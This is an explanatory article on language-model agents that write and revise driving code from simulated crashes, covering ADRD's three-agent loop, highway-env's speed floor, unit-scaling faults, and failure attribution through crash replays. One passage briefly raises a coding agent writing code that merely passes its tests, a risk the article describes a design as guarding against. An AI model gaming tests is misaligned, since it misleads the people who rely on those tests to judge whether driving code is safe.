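# Driving code written by language-model agents and revised from simulated crashes: how the loop works and what it can guarantee

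## What it means for a language model to write driving code

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text from an enormous body of existing text, including source code. When asked for a Python function that decides when a car should brake, it will usually return one that runs. Since 2024, several research groups have used this ability to make driving code, which maps what a vehicle observes to a driving decision or a control command. In a cycle called the revision loop, the researchers let the code drive a simulated car, give the model a report of what went wrong, and have it revise the code. The final program is ordinary software, mostly nested if-statements, that a programmer can read. It contains no language model.

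### The parts of a driving system

Driving software has three jobs. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and other sensors into a description of the surroundings, such as a lorry 40 metres ahead in the same lane, moving at 22 metres a second. Decision-making is choosing a response, such as slowing down or moving left. Motion control carries out the response by calculating, many times a second, how far to turn the wheel and how hard to press the accelerator or brake.

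Generated code mostly makes the driving decisions. In the best-defined example, *ADRD* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three language-model agents (a planner, a coder and a summariser) together produce one Python function. Once a second, the function receives a table of vehicle positions and speeds and returns one of five actions: carry on, slow down, speed up, change lane to the left or change lane to the right. The simulator supplies the table, free of sensor error, and its built-in controllers turn a lane change into steering.

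In other projects, the generated code controls the car at a lower level. In *LangProp* (Ishida, Corrado and colleagues, 2024), the code chooses a speed level and a turning angle, and leaves throttle, brake and steering to a PID controller, a standard formula that keeps correcting the difference between a wanted value and the actual one. *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lets the program set steering, throttle and brake itself. None of these programs processes camera images. A good driving record from any of them is evidence about decisions made with accurate information about the road, and a real car's information is seldom completely accurate.

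### A model that drives and a model that programs

A language model can also drive without writing any program. *DiLu* (Wen, Fu et al., 2023) is the standard example. At every decision step, software describes the traffic in words, retrieves the most similar past situations from a memory, and puts both into a prompt. The model then reasons in writing and chooses an action, which the car carries out. Without stored memories, the median run lasted fewer than five steps of a thirty-step drive before a collision. With 40 memories, the median was more than 25 steps.

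In the newest case, *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) put four general-purpose models in charge of a real Toyota Corolla on a 127-metre course of cones in a car park, with a safety driver ready to brake. Each model could request camera frames and send commands specifying direction, steering percentage, speed and duration. The car kept executing one command while the model worked on the next. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the finish on its second attempt, in just under five minutes. The best attempts of the other three covered 45%, 11% and 6% of the course.

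Delay was part of the problem. The median wait before a driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the time one of Astra's commands took effect, the car, moving at walking pace, had typically travelled about 4 metres since the last camera picture. At a motorway speed of 30 metres a second, it would travel 147 metres in 4.9 seconds. Faster models would shorten that distance, but they would not have prevented most of the failures, because eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models misread which side of a line of cones the lane was on.

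Ishida and colleagues point out that their system needs the language model only while the code is being written, so the car can drive without it. The model can therefore spend an hour on a rule that the car applies in an instant. Zeng and colleagues timed their generated code at under a microsecond per decision, compared with 12 to 14 seconds for DiLu. People can also read and change the rules. If the car follows too closely, an engineer can find the line that sets the following distance and edit one number, whereas a neural network trained to drive has no such line.

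When a language model writes driving code in advance, the designer gets fast application of rules for situations that a person or a model foresaw, but gives up slower judgement about the situation at hand. Wen and colleagues motivate DiLu with the example of a truck that is about to lose its cargo. A human driver who has never seen this before still keeps back, and a language model that chooses each action might do the same. A program written last month has a rule for loose cargo only if the model thought of one then, and it couldn't apply that rule if its input were a table of positions and speeds, which doesn't include cargo.

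### What a driving simulator computes

A simulator holds the position, speed and heading of every vehicle and updates them in small time steps. At each step it computes what the other road users do, moves every road user, and checks for collisions. At fixed intervals it sends the driving code an observation and receives a decision for the ego vehicle, the car under the code's control. Each run needs a scenario, which specifies a road, the other road users and their starting conditions.

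ADRD and DiLu use highway-env, a free simulator of simplified traffic. In its standard motorway task, according to its documentation, the controlled car shares four straight lanes with 50 others for 40 seconds. The simulator updates the physics 15 times a second, but the driving code selects an action only once a second, so a car at 30 metres a second travels 30 metres between decisions. The task rewards speed, keeping right and avoiding collisions. It has no junctions, pedestrians or traffic lights.

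highway-env's *Kinematics* page gives a "bicycle model", which treats the car as one front wheel and one rear wheel. Speed changes at exactly the commanded acceleration, and heading changes at a rate that depends on speed, steering angle and the car's length. The model has no term for tyre grip, so the simulated car would brake as well on ice as on dry asphalt.

The other cars follow a formula too. highway-env's *Behavior* page gives it as the Intelligent Driver Model:

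acceleration = a(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (D/d)²), with D = d₀ + Tv + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the speed its driver would like, d the gap to the vehicle in front and D the gap the driver would like. D grows with speed and with Δv, the rate at which the car is catching up. The constants are a maximum acceleration a, a comfortable braking rate b, a minimum gap d₀, a time gap T and an exponent δ. If, for example, d₀ is 10 metres and T is 1.5 seconds, the driver of a car at a steady 25 metres a second would like a gap of 47.5 metres. If the ego vehicle pulls in 20 metres ahead of that car at the same speed, the last term rises to (47.5/20)², about 5.6, and the car brakes hard.

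In the first meaning of "closed loop", the code's action changes the traffic, and the code must then respond to the changed traffic. An open-loop test replays a recording, so the car behind behaves the same whatever the code decides. Closed-loop simulation is clearly the better test, but its results depend on the formulas that control the other cars. Every car in highway-env brakes for a vehicle that cuts in, and driving code can come to depend on that braking.

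Papers use "closed loop" in two senses. Wen and colleagues use it for driving tasks in which the car reacts to traffic, a loop that runs every second while the car drives. Zeng and colleagues also use it for their system of three agents, because crash results go back to the agents that wrote the code. This second loop runs once per rewrite, and "revision loop" is a clearer name for it.

CARLA, the more elaborate of the two simulators, renders towns in three dimensions, with pedestrians, traffic lights and simulated cameras. A CARLA module called the traffic manager controls the other vehicles. Sygkounas and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 write and revise driving programs for one CARLA town, and also write increasingly difficult traffic to challenge them, including cars that brake abruptly or run red lights. In a second town that the process had never used, the resulting mix of programs succeeded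 in 71% of runs, where any collision, red-light violation or timeout counted as failure. That is respectable for code with no human author, but the programs had exact information about nearby road users.

Any claim about how quickly driving code makes decisions in CARLA depends on whether the simulator ran in synchronous mode. In that mode, according to the CARLA documentation, the simulator waits for the program before computing the next step, which covers 0.05 seconds in the documentation's example. Code can therefore take ten seconds over a decision without any simulated time passing, whereas the Corolla in the car park kept rolling while its code ran.

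### Why readable code can still be unsafe

Here is a piece of driving code, made up for illustration and far shorter than a real one:

```python
def on_step(observation):
    speed = observation["ego"]["vx"]
    gap = observation["car_ahead"]["x"]
    if gap < speed ** 2 / (2 * 6.0):   # stopping distance, braking at 6 m/s²
        return "SLOWER"
    return "IDLE"                      # keep speed and lane
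```

The function follows a simple, cautious rule, which is to slow down if the gap ahead is shorter than the distance the car needs to stop. In a worked example on highway-env's *Observations* page, the ego vehicle travels at 15 metres a second and the next vehicle is 8 metres ahead. The stopping distance is 15² / 12, or 18.75 metres, so the function should return SLOWER. But highway-env rescales observations by default, and in this example it divides distances by 100 and speeds by 20. The function therefore receives 0.08 and 0.75, computes a stopping distance of 0.75² / 12, or 0.047, and keeps the car's speed because the gap is larger. A reviewer who reads only the function could miss the fault, because it lies in the units of the inputs.

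The same page documents other features of the table that can cause errors. By default, the table leaves out vehicles behind the ego vehicle, so a rule such as "move left if no listed car is near in the left lane" can steer it into the path of a car approaching fast from behind. The table also has a fixed number of rows and fills unused ones with zeros. Where positions are relative to the ego vehicle, an empty row looks like a car at the ego vehicle's own position unless the code checks the column that marks real vehicles.

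Readable code helps once something has visibly gone wrong. Ishida and colleagues investigated cars that never started moving and found that the code chose zero speed whenever the current speed was near zero. But they went looking only after the failure, and their program was short enough to search. One decision tree in Zeng and colleagues' experiments was 34 levels deep, and few people can keep track of 34 nested conditions.

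The label "safe to run" also means little on its own. *Code as Policies* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2022), a Google robotics project, applies a check of that name before executing generated code. The check looks for import statements, variable names that begin with a double underscore, and calls to two Python functions that execute arbitrary text. This is sensible protection for the computer, but a program that drives a robot arm into a person would pass. The underlying difficulty, as the survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) describes it, is that code is discrete and symbolic, while physical execution is continuous, partly random and constrained by things like calibration and contact.

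### Testing, formal verification and validation

Engineers have several ways to look for such faults, and their names are easy to confuse. Suppose the specification, which states precisely what the code must and must not do, forbids starting a change to the left lane while another vehicle in that lane is within 15 metres, ahead or behind.

Testing means running the code on chosen cases and comparing the result with the requirement. For example, an engineer puts the ego vehicle behind a slow lorry, places a car 12 metres back in the left lane, and checks that the ego vehicle does not pull out. If it stays in its lane, the code has met the requirement in that scenario and may also meet it in similar ones.

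Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the code, or a model of it, meets the specification under stated assumptions. Here it would establish that no possible table of observations with a vehicle inside the 15 metres can make the function return a left lane change. This covers more cases than anyone could ever run. It also leans on its assumptions, and one of them is that the table lists every vehicle nearby. With highway-env's default settings the car 12 metres back may be missing from the table, and the proof would hold while the ego vehicle pulled out in front of it. (Many engineers use plain "verification" for any check against a specification, tests included. The word "formal" marks the proof.)

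Validation checks whether the specification, and the vehicle that meets it, are right for real roads. If a motorcycle is 16 metres back and closing at 15 metres a second, the 15-metre rule permits the lane change, but the motorcycle reaches the car about one second later, at the next decision. Tests against the rule would still all pass, and the proof would be valid. Somebody has to notice from traffic data, a test track or experience that 15 metres is too short.

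Nobody in the car industry seems to think generated code can skip these steps. *Survey of GenAI for Automotive Software Development* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2025) concludes that language models' tendency to produce believable errors makes it almost impossible to use their output directly, without verification. In the workflow the survey draws from the literature, developers usually generate code for a simulator first and keep a human reviewer involved.

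### Where the idea came from

The idea of having a language model write control programs started with robots. In September 2022 Liang and colleagues showed that a model could turn an instruction such as "move rightwards until you see the apple" into a few lines of Python that read an object detector and call the robot's movement functions. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) treats that work as the template for what it calls programmatic policy generation. In May 2023 *Voyager*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues, added revision. It ran each generated program in the video game Minecraft, fed error messages and the game's responses back to GPT-4, and had it rewrite the program, moving on to another task if four rounds brought no success. Work on driving followed in January 2024 with LangProp, from the British company Wayve and the University of Oxford. *LLM4AD* (2024), a review of language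 models in driving, describes LaMPilot-Bench, a benchmark of 4,900 traffic scenes built on highway-env. In June 2025 Zeng and colleagues at Tsinghua University divided the work among three agents. The planner writes driving tactics in ordinary language, and the coder turns them into Python. The summariser reads the collision report, a record of the moments before a simulated crash, and decides which of the other two has to change its work.

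## Setting up the planner, coder and summariser

ADRD has five parts that run in a fixed order. The information module and the testing module connect the language model to the simulator. The planner, the coder and the summariser are language-model agents. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, all three ran on OpenAI's o3-mini, each with its own prompt.

| Part | What it receives | What it produces |
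|---|---|---|
| Information module | Lane count and width, vehicle positions and speeds, traffic rules | A description of these in ordinary language |
| Planner | The description, a driving style and, after a crash, its earlier tactics with advice | A list of driving tactics |
| Coder | The tactics, the meaning of each input variable and, after a crash, its earlier code with advice | A complete Python function, `on_step(observation)` |
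| Testing module | The function | A simulated drive and, after a crash, a collision report |
| Summariser | The collision report, the tactics and the code | A verdict on which of the two is at fault, with advice |

### Writing the tactics

The planner's prompt opens with fixed instructions on its role, the five available actions and the format of its reply. The driving style follows. Under the conservative style, the planner should first consider keeping or reducing speed, then changing lane, and should speed up or overtake only when that is clearly safe. After a crash, the prompt also contains the previous tactics and the summariser's advice, and the planner may add a tactic to the old list or try a different one.

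Each tactic has a name, a condition for using it, a priority and steps to follow. Zeng and colleagues' example, "Active Lane Change Operation", applies when the car is much closer to the vehicle ahead than the safe distance and is catching up fast. The car looks for enough space in an adjacent lane, trying the left first unless it is already in the leftmost lane. It then judges whether the move is safe given the other vehicles' speeds and, if so, changes lane at once. If it can't change lane, it falls back on a second tactic, "Conservative Deceleration".

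That fallback is the only sign of a priority in the example, and the reply format in the published prompt has no field for one. Anyone rebuilding the system should add one, because two tactics can easily apply in the same second, and without a stated order the coder has to choose between them.

### Turning tactics into a function

The coder's prompt contains the tactics, a list of input variables with their meanings, and the required form of the function. Zeng and colleagues require a complete function every time, even for a small correction, so that the testing module can load the reply directly. But this means the coder rewrites the whole program at each revision and may change lines that worked.

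For the lane-change tactic, a coder could reasonably write something like this (an illustration, with the calculation of the variables left out):

```python
if gap < 0.5 * safe_distance and closing_speed > 3:
    if lane > 0:                    # not in the leftmost lane
        if left_lane_safe:
            return "LANE_LEFT"
    elif right_lane_safe:
        return "LANE_RIGHT"
    return "SLOWER"
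```

The tactic contains no numbers, so the coder had to make up the 0.5 and the 3, and define a safe distance somewhere above these lines. The tactic is also to prefer the left lane if the car is not in the leftmost one, and "otherwise" to consider the right. The code treats "otherwise" as "if the car is in the leftmost lane", so in a middle lane with the left side blocked and the right side empty, the car slows down behind the obstacle without checking the right lane. "Otherwise" may well have meant "if the left lane has no room".

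Errors of this kind are common when one agent plans and another codes. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Bridging the Planner-Coder Gap*, took programming problems that three multi-agent systems had solved, reworded them without changing the meaning, and looked for versions on which all ten attempts failed. The share of problems solved fell by between 7.9% and 83.3%, depending on the system, model and problem set. The researchers examined 150 of the failures by hand and found that 113 (75.3%) occurred because the coder wrongly implemented a correct plan, and 23 because the plan itself was faulty.

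The most frequent cause of failure was a core concept that the plan left undefined. In one case, the task was to delete every element that occurs more than once in a list. The plan correctly called for removing all duplicates, but the coder kept one copy of each. A coder could misread "safe distance" in a driving tactic in the same way. Other causes were missing branches, unhandled edge cases and phrases about quantity such as "at least as much as". The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, all well behind today's. The stronger ones failed less often, but even a perfect coder can't recover a number that the planner left out.

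To address these failures, Lyu and colleagues ran several rewordings of each problem and put a monitor agent between the planner and the coder. The monitor spells out the plan's concepts and edge cases, then checks the code against them. Together, the two measures repaired 40.0% to 88.9% of the failures. A simpler version for driving would require the planner to give a number, with its unit, for every distance and speed in a tactic.

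### Sending a crash back

The testing module runs the function until it reaches the time limit or a dangerous event occurs. After a crash, it writes the collision report, covering the paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours over the last T time steps. Zeng and colleagues don't give a value for T. The summariser's instructions list typical faults of the planner, such as overly aggressive or contradictory rules, and of the coder, such as wrong safety checks or missing edge cases.

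In the published summariser prompt, the section headed "Collision Reports" contains placeholders for the previous code and the refinement advice instead of the collision report. The same two placeholders end the coder's prompt, so this looks like a copying error. Anyone who builds the loop straight from the paper's appendix will have a summariser that diagnoses crashes without receiving the report.

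### Crashes that no code can prevent

Zeng and colleagues settled several parts of the setup before any model wrote code, including the function's input. The function receives exact positions and speeds one observation at a time, so it can't tell a braking car from one driving steadily at the same speed unless the coder writes it to store earlier values.

According to the Farama Foundation's *Actions* page in the highway-env documentation, the five actions only set a target lane and a target speed for the built-in controllers. The function can't begin a lane change and a slowdown in the same second. The simulator also doesn't check that a lane change is safe. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.controller*, the ego vehicle only has to be able to reach the new lane from its current position, even if another car is in the way.

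Speed has five levels in ADRD: 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 metres a second. `SLOWER` selects the level below the one nearest the car's current speed. The controller then sets the acceleration to

acceleration = (target speed − current speed) / 0.6

which removes a little over four fifths of the difference within a second. At the lowest level there is nothing further down to select, so `SLOWER` leaves the target at 20 metres a second, or 72 kilometres an hour. The ego vehicle can't stop, and it can't drive at the speed of a traffic jam.

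The other cars can slow to below 20 metres a second. According to the Farama Foundation's *Source code for highway_env.vehicle.behavior*, they can brake at up to 6 metres a second squared and have no minimum speed. Crowding alone is enough to slow them. With the simulator's settings, a car travelling at 20 metres a second has a desired gap of 40 metres to the car in front. If the actual gap is half that and both cars are moving at the same speed, the Intelligent Driver Model gives a deceleration of at least 3 × (4 − 1), or 9, metres a second squared. The simulator caps this at 6, and the car immediately drops below 20 metres a second.

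Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres a second on a four-lane road. Four cars are driving side by side 24 metres ahead, one in each lane, all at 12 metres a second, so the ego vehicle gains on them at 8 metres a second. `IDLE` and `SLOWER` both keep it at 20, `FASTER` makes it crash sooner, and a lane change puts it behind a different car at the same speed. Whatever the function returns, the ego vehicle crashes within about three seconds. A real car braking at 6 metres a second squared would slow to the others' speed after gaining 8² / 12, or 5.3 metres.

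Some other crashes can be avoided only by acting early. From 40 metres a second, the ego vehicle needs four `SLOWER` decisions in a row to get down to about 20. Meanwhile, it gains roughly 42 metres on a car doing a steady 20, compared with 33 metres under constant braking at 6 metres a second squared. A rule that starts slowing when the gap is 40 metres is therefore too late at top speed if the neighbouring lanes are full. If the slow car pulls in just after one decision, the ego vehicle gains up to 20 metres more before the next.

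Zeng and colleagues knew about the speed floor. They tell the planner that braking is impossible and that it should consider changing lane when slowing down is not enough, which helps if a lane is free. But the published prompt requires the summariser to attribute a crash to either the tactics or the code, with no option for a crash that neither could have prevented. After the collision with the four cars, the summariser will presumably still identify something to correct, and the next revision may damage a sound rule.

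A builder can screen out such cases with a program that replays the last three seconds before the crash with every possible sequence of actions. Five actions over three seconds give only 5³, or 125, sequences. If all of them end in a crash, the function could not have avoided it in that time, and the cause lies earlier or in the interface.

Removing the floor is better still. The list of speed levels is a setting in highway-env, and ADRD's list differs from the default of 20, 25 and 30. With levels every 5 metres a second from 0 to 40, two `SLOWER` decisions would keep the ego vehicle from gaining more than about 7 metres on the four cars. The levels should be evenly spaced because the simulator relies on even spacing to find the nearest one. Farama Foundation also documents a continuous mode in which the code sets throttle and steering directly, with braking of up to 5 metres a second squared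 by default. Either change would alter the task, so the results would no longer be comparable with ADRD's.

### Three agents or one

Zeng and colleagues give two main reasons for dividing the work. First, writing tactics in ordinary language before writing code makes the reasoning easier and lets a person read and edit the plan. Second, a separate summariser saves computation, because the planner and coder don't both have to reflect after every crash, and it gives each agent a simpler job.

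These expectations are sensible, but the paper doesn't test them. Zeng and colleagues compare their system with DiLu and with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but not with one agent doing all three jobs. They also don't report how many revisions their programs went through or when they stopped revising. A single agent with the same number of attempts might have done as well.

According to the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a fair comparison between single agents and teams needs comparable models, tools and computing budgets. Experiments close to that standard have mostly favoured single agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat five kinds of team on questions that require combining several facts, when both had the same budget of thinking tokens (the small chunks of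 text in which a model reasons). The exception was when the single agent could no longer make good use of a long context.

Part of the explanation may be that coordination takes extra turns, which leaves less reasoning for each one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) covers 260 configurations, with reasoning matched at an average of 4,800 tokens per trial. "Hybrid" teams took 44.3 turns and single agents about seven, so the teams had roughly 110 tokens of reasoning per turn, compared with 670 for the single agents.

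Role names alone seem to have very little effect. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini on tabular data and found no gain from giving agents professional titles. Giving an agent a special tool for its role helped only where the tool constrained how the agent worked. *Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) reports a cleaner test on mathematics problems, which removed the role instructions but kept the agents, their order and their budget. Without roles, every agent in the team gave its own final answer in at least 84.6% of first rounds, compared with at most 12% with roles. The instructions did make the agents specialise, but they did not improve the team's first answer.

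None of those tasks involves writing control code. The closest evidence comes from *WybeCoder* (2026), a system that writes programs together with proofs of their correctness. Splitting the work into subgoals for several agents clearly helped Gemini 3, while Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 did better as single agents working step by step. Because the better setup depended on the model, these results are a poor basis for a general rule, and ADRD used o3-mini, which is older than all three models.

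Developers still split the work between roles. In March 2026 Anthropic described a planner, a generator and an evaluator that built complete applications over several hours, an arrangement much like ADRD's three roles. *Code as Agent Harness* argues that, in general, separate roles make the process more capable and easier to inspect and control. For driving code, ease of inspection is the stronger argument, because a safety engineer can read a page of tactics and object to one of them before any code exists.

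Separating the agents also helps more when they have different information and powers. In an experiment with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) pairs a coder with a tester. The tester writes its own tests, keeps them and reruns them on each new version. The coder sees written feedback and the names of the failed tests, but not the test files, which makes it harder to write code that merely passes the tests. Only the tester can approve the final program. ADRD's summariser gives advice after a crash but has no such authority, and the ADRD paper names no agent that can refuse a revision.

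This evidence gives builders good reason to keep the tactics in a readable document and the tests outside the coder's control. It is still unclear whether the planner needs to be a separate agent. A builder can easily test this for any given model by giving a single agent all three sets of instructions, with the same token budget and scenarios, and comparing its results with those of the three-agent setup.

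### A later design that checks before it drives

*DrivingAgent* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses language-model agents to write parts of a driving system, but with far more control over what goes into the system. Its design agent writes adapters rather than driving rules. Adapters are small neural networks that connect to an existing neural driving system and feed it extra information, for example from a model that recognises unusual objects.

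Before writing any code, the agent writes a specification of where the adapter attaches, what it reads, what it returns, how to train it and how long it may take. Fixed software checks and a second language-model check then compare the code with the specification. They confirm, for instance, that every input the adapter declares exists at the point where it attaches. The agent repairs any mismatches. Adapters that pass get a short trial training run, then full training, then a final check against limits on quality and delay.

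The same idea would suit ADRD, which sends the coder's function straight to the simulator. If the specification gave each variable's unit and range, a simple program could run the function on a few known rows and check that it returns a command to slow down when it should. This would reveal, without any simulated crashes, when rescaled speeds make an otherwise correct stopping-distance rule fail.

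Xia and colleagues' results are encouraging but limited. On recorded drives from the nuScenes data set, the original system's planned paths had a collision rate of 0.057%. All five adapters they reported lowered it, the best to 0.031%, although one also increased the planned path's average distance from the human driver's from 0.647 metres to 0.745. If the rate is a share of the 6,019 frames the system ran on, the best adapter reduced collisions from between three and four to about two. The tests were also open-loop.

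DrivingAgent also differs from ADRD in keeping a small language model in the system while it drives. The model selects which components to run and which earlier results to reuse. A call takes about 0.65 seconds, but it doesn't hold up control because the system keeps driving on the current schedule during the call. However, the running system is no longer a program that an engineer can read from beginning to end.

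### What to fix before the first run

Before the first prompt goes out, the builder should write down:

- the unit, range, origin and sign of every input, with one worked row. EnvPool, another package that offers the highway task, supplies rescaled speeds in the observation table and the ego vehicle's speed in metres a second in a separate field, so the two are easy to mix up;
- which vehicles the table includes, how far it reaches ahead and behind, and how an empty row looks;
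- what each action does at its limit, such as `SLOWER` at the lowest speed or `LANE_LEFT` in the leftmost lane, and what the car does if the function crashes or returns something else;
- the lowest speed and hardest braking available to the ego vehicle, compared with those of the other cars;
- the time between decisions, and whether the function may remember earlier observations;
- a number for every "safe", "close" and "fast" in the tactics, and an order of priority among them;
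- the code version, scenario and starting state that each collision report must carry, since otherwise, as *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* warns, an agent can end up repairing a fault that no longer exists;
- who may accept a revision, on what tests, and after how many attempts the loop stops.

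## Turning a collision report into a code revision

Suppose the loop produces the following crash. The ego vehicle is travelling at 40 metres a second, 40 metres behind a car that holds a steady 20, and both neighbouring lanes are full. The planner's tactic was to slow down when the car ahead is "too close", and the coder wrote:

```python
if gap < 25:
    return "SLOWER"
return "IDLE"
```

To keep the arithmetic simple, let each `SLOWER` take 5 metres a second off the speed at once. The function decides once a second:

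| Time | Gap | Action | Speed after the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 40 m | `IDLE` | 40 m/s |
| 1 s | 20 m | `SLOWER` | 35 m/s |
| 2 s | 5 m | `SLOWER` | 30 m/s |
| 2.5 s | contact | | |

The summariser has to explain this crash and advise the planner or coder what to change. Raising the 25 to 41 would prevent this crash, but the ego vehicle would then crash when the starting gap is 45 metres.

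### What the report should hold

In ADRD, the collision report consists of the recent paths of the ego vehicle and its neighbours. For this crash, that means little more than the gaps and speeds in the table, and at least four different faults would produce exactly the same numbers:

- The tactic specified 25 metres, which is too short.
- The tactic specified a longer distance, and the coder wrote 25.
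- The distance rule is sound, but an earlier branch, such as one that holds speed while looking for a free lane, returned `IDLE` at the first decision.
- The function returned `SLOWER` from the start, but each command took effect one second late.

To tell these apart, the summariser needs a line like this for every decision, along with the full text of the tactics:

```
0 s | gap 40.0 m, closing at 20.0 m/s | tactic: Conservative Deceleration
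    | gap < 25: false | returned IDLE | target speed 40 m/s
```

The line records the input the function received, the tactic in force, the branch taken, the action returned and the simulator's resulting target speed. Python can trace which lines of a function run, so the coder does not have to add log messages to produce this record.

The driving function's inputs are probably the most valuable addition to a collision report. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three systems of language-model agents, and experts marked the component and the step responsible for each failure. A language-model agent with the full record named the right component in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the inputs to each step and the description of the system, the scores fell to 54% and 17%. Removing only the inputs lowered the step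 score to 19%. These were web-research and programming tasks, but a record of a car's path has the same gap, because it shows what the car did but not what the function received.

The format of the report matters too. In *On Simulation-Guided LLM-based Code Generation for Safe Autonomous Driving Software*, Nouri, Andersson and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4 could not reliably interpret their simulator's tables of positions and velocities. They wrote a script to turn the tables into sentences, such as "Ego was involved in a collision at time: 13.3 seconds", followed by the speed and the other vehicle's name. This report is readable, but any of the four faults above could have produced it.

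### Tactics or code

With a fuller report, the summariser can first compare the branch with the tactic. If the tactic called for slowing at 50 metres and the code has 25, the coder made the mistake. If the code follows the tactic and the car still crashes, the planner has to change the tactic. Here the tactic gave no distance, only "too close", so the code can't be checked against it. The faulty number is in the code, but the advice should go to the planner, because otherwise the coder will guess again.

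Zeng and colleagues report how long their programs drove without a crash, but not how often the summariser blamed the right agent. The closest measurements come from research on failure attribution, in which a language model reads the log of a failed task and names the agent and the step responsible. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the usual benchmark, on which early attempts named the right step in fewer than 10% of long logs.

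Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. On short logs, averaging nine steps, the models identified the right step 43% to 52% of the time. On long logs, averaging 29 steps, they did so 25% to 39% of the time. The scores on long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so the best and worst models at finding the step were probably only four logs apart. The models identified the right agent in 57% to 67% of the short logs and 57% to 82% of the long ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports that every method it compared was much worse at finding the step than the agent.

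ADRD's summariser has only two agents to choose between, which makes its task easier, but random guessing would be right half the time. For revising the code, identifying the step that failed matters more than identifying the agent, because knowing that the coder is at fault is little help without knowing which line failed.

Some failures may have no single cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the official step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. They also found that several changes could each repair the same failed task. In the example too, a longer slowing distance, a lower top speed or an earlier lane change might each have prevented the crash. Labelling conventions also differ. Chen and colleagues' rule assigns responsibility to a later agent if its job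 was to catch the mistake and it missed it.

A builder can measure the summariser directly by planting known faults in a program that drives well, some in the tactics and some in the code, and counting the summariser's correct verdicts. The planted faults might also supply the labelled failures needed to train a classifier that finds the faulty step from a model's internal activations. When Zheng and colleagues asked Qwen 7B, a small open model, for the faulty step, it was right on at most 14% of the short logs. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations found the step in 48%.

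### Crashes with an outside cause

Suppose the slower car had pulled in 20 metres in front of the ego vehicle instead of being ahead all along. The gap would be 20 metres, then 5, and then the cars would collide, as in the last two decisions of the original crash. A report that covers only those two decisions can't distinguish a late reaction from another driver's dangerous move. No slowing rule could have prevented this crash after the cut-in, because even if the ego vehicle started slowing at once, it would gain 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 metres on the other car, more than the 20-metre gap.

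*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) offers a way to sort such cases. It restarts the simulation one reaction time before the crash with a modified driving policy. If no modification avoids the crash, the case is probably irrelevant to the policy's design. It restarts this late because going back further could change the whole course of the drive. In the example, though, a half-second reaction time would restart the drive at a gap of 5 metres, where slowing can't prevent the crash, and a builder would wrongly discard a crash that the code could have avoided two seconds earlier. It is better to step back one decision at a time until some action prevents the crash.

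The fault may also be in the interface between the function and the car. If every `SLOWER` took effect one second late, the function could return the right action at 40 metres and the car would still follow the path in the table. A report with both the returned action and the target speed makes the delay obvious. Without those columns, the summariser's advice would probably be to slow earlier. The revised threshold would then hide a timing fault that might behave differently in another simulator or a real car.

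Rerunning a crash in the simulator can also mislead an investigator. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021) studied simulated collisions of Openpilot, a driver-assistance program, in CARLA. If the investigator replaces a suspect component and runs the scenario again, the collision may disappear only because the communication delay between CARLA and Openpilot changed between runs. The study therefore holds the other influences constant before attributing the collision to the component.

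*ROCAS* (2024) searches for outside causes more systematically, using accidents of Apollo, Baidu's driving system. It replays the accident, varies the behaviour of the other road users, and looks for the first module whose output deviates. It then varies the system's settings to find a misconfiguration. A highway-env function has far fewer parts, but the builder should at least run the unchanged crash several times from the same starting state. If it doesn't crash every time, a single successful replay after a change is weak evidence that the change prevented the crash.

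### Replaying the crash with one action changed

The summariser's diagnosis is a guess until someone tests it. Ma and colleagues' system tests a diagnosis by restoring the failed run up to the suspect step, changing that step, and rerunning everything after it. The diagnosis gains support if the failure goes away, and is refuted if the failure persists even though the change took effect. This settled 30% to 60% of the diagnoses, depending on the tasks, and turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on the two main sets.

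In the example, the diagnosis might be that the ego vehicle slowed one second too late. Testing this means restoring the state at 0 seconds and replacing `IDLE` with `SLOWER`. The outcome then depends on how the later actions are chosen.

If the replay keeps the recorded actions, the car slows again at 1 and 2 seconds, and the gaps are 40, 25, 15 and 10 metres. The function takes over at 10 metres and slows the car once more. The two cars then travel at the same speed, which supports the diagnosis.

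If the function takes over right after the changed action, the gap at 1 second is exactly 25 metres. That is not below 25, so the function returns `IDLE`. The gap falls to 10 metres, the function slows the car, and the cars touch at 3 seconds. The same bad threshold has caused a second late reaction, so the diagnosis is still correct, although this replay alone would seem to refute it. The first replay shows that slowing at 0 seconds was early enough, and the second shows that changing one decision doesn't prevent the crash with this program, so the rule has to change.

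Replaying the decision at 1 second shows that no other action does better than `SLOWER`, which the function returned, because the neighbouring lanes are full. So the last decision that could have prevented the crash was the one at 0 seconds, and the branch that returned `IDLE` is the one to revise.

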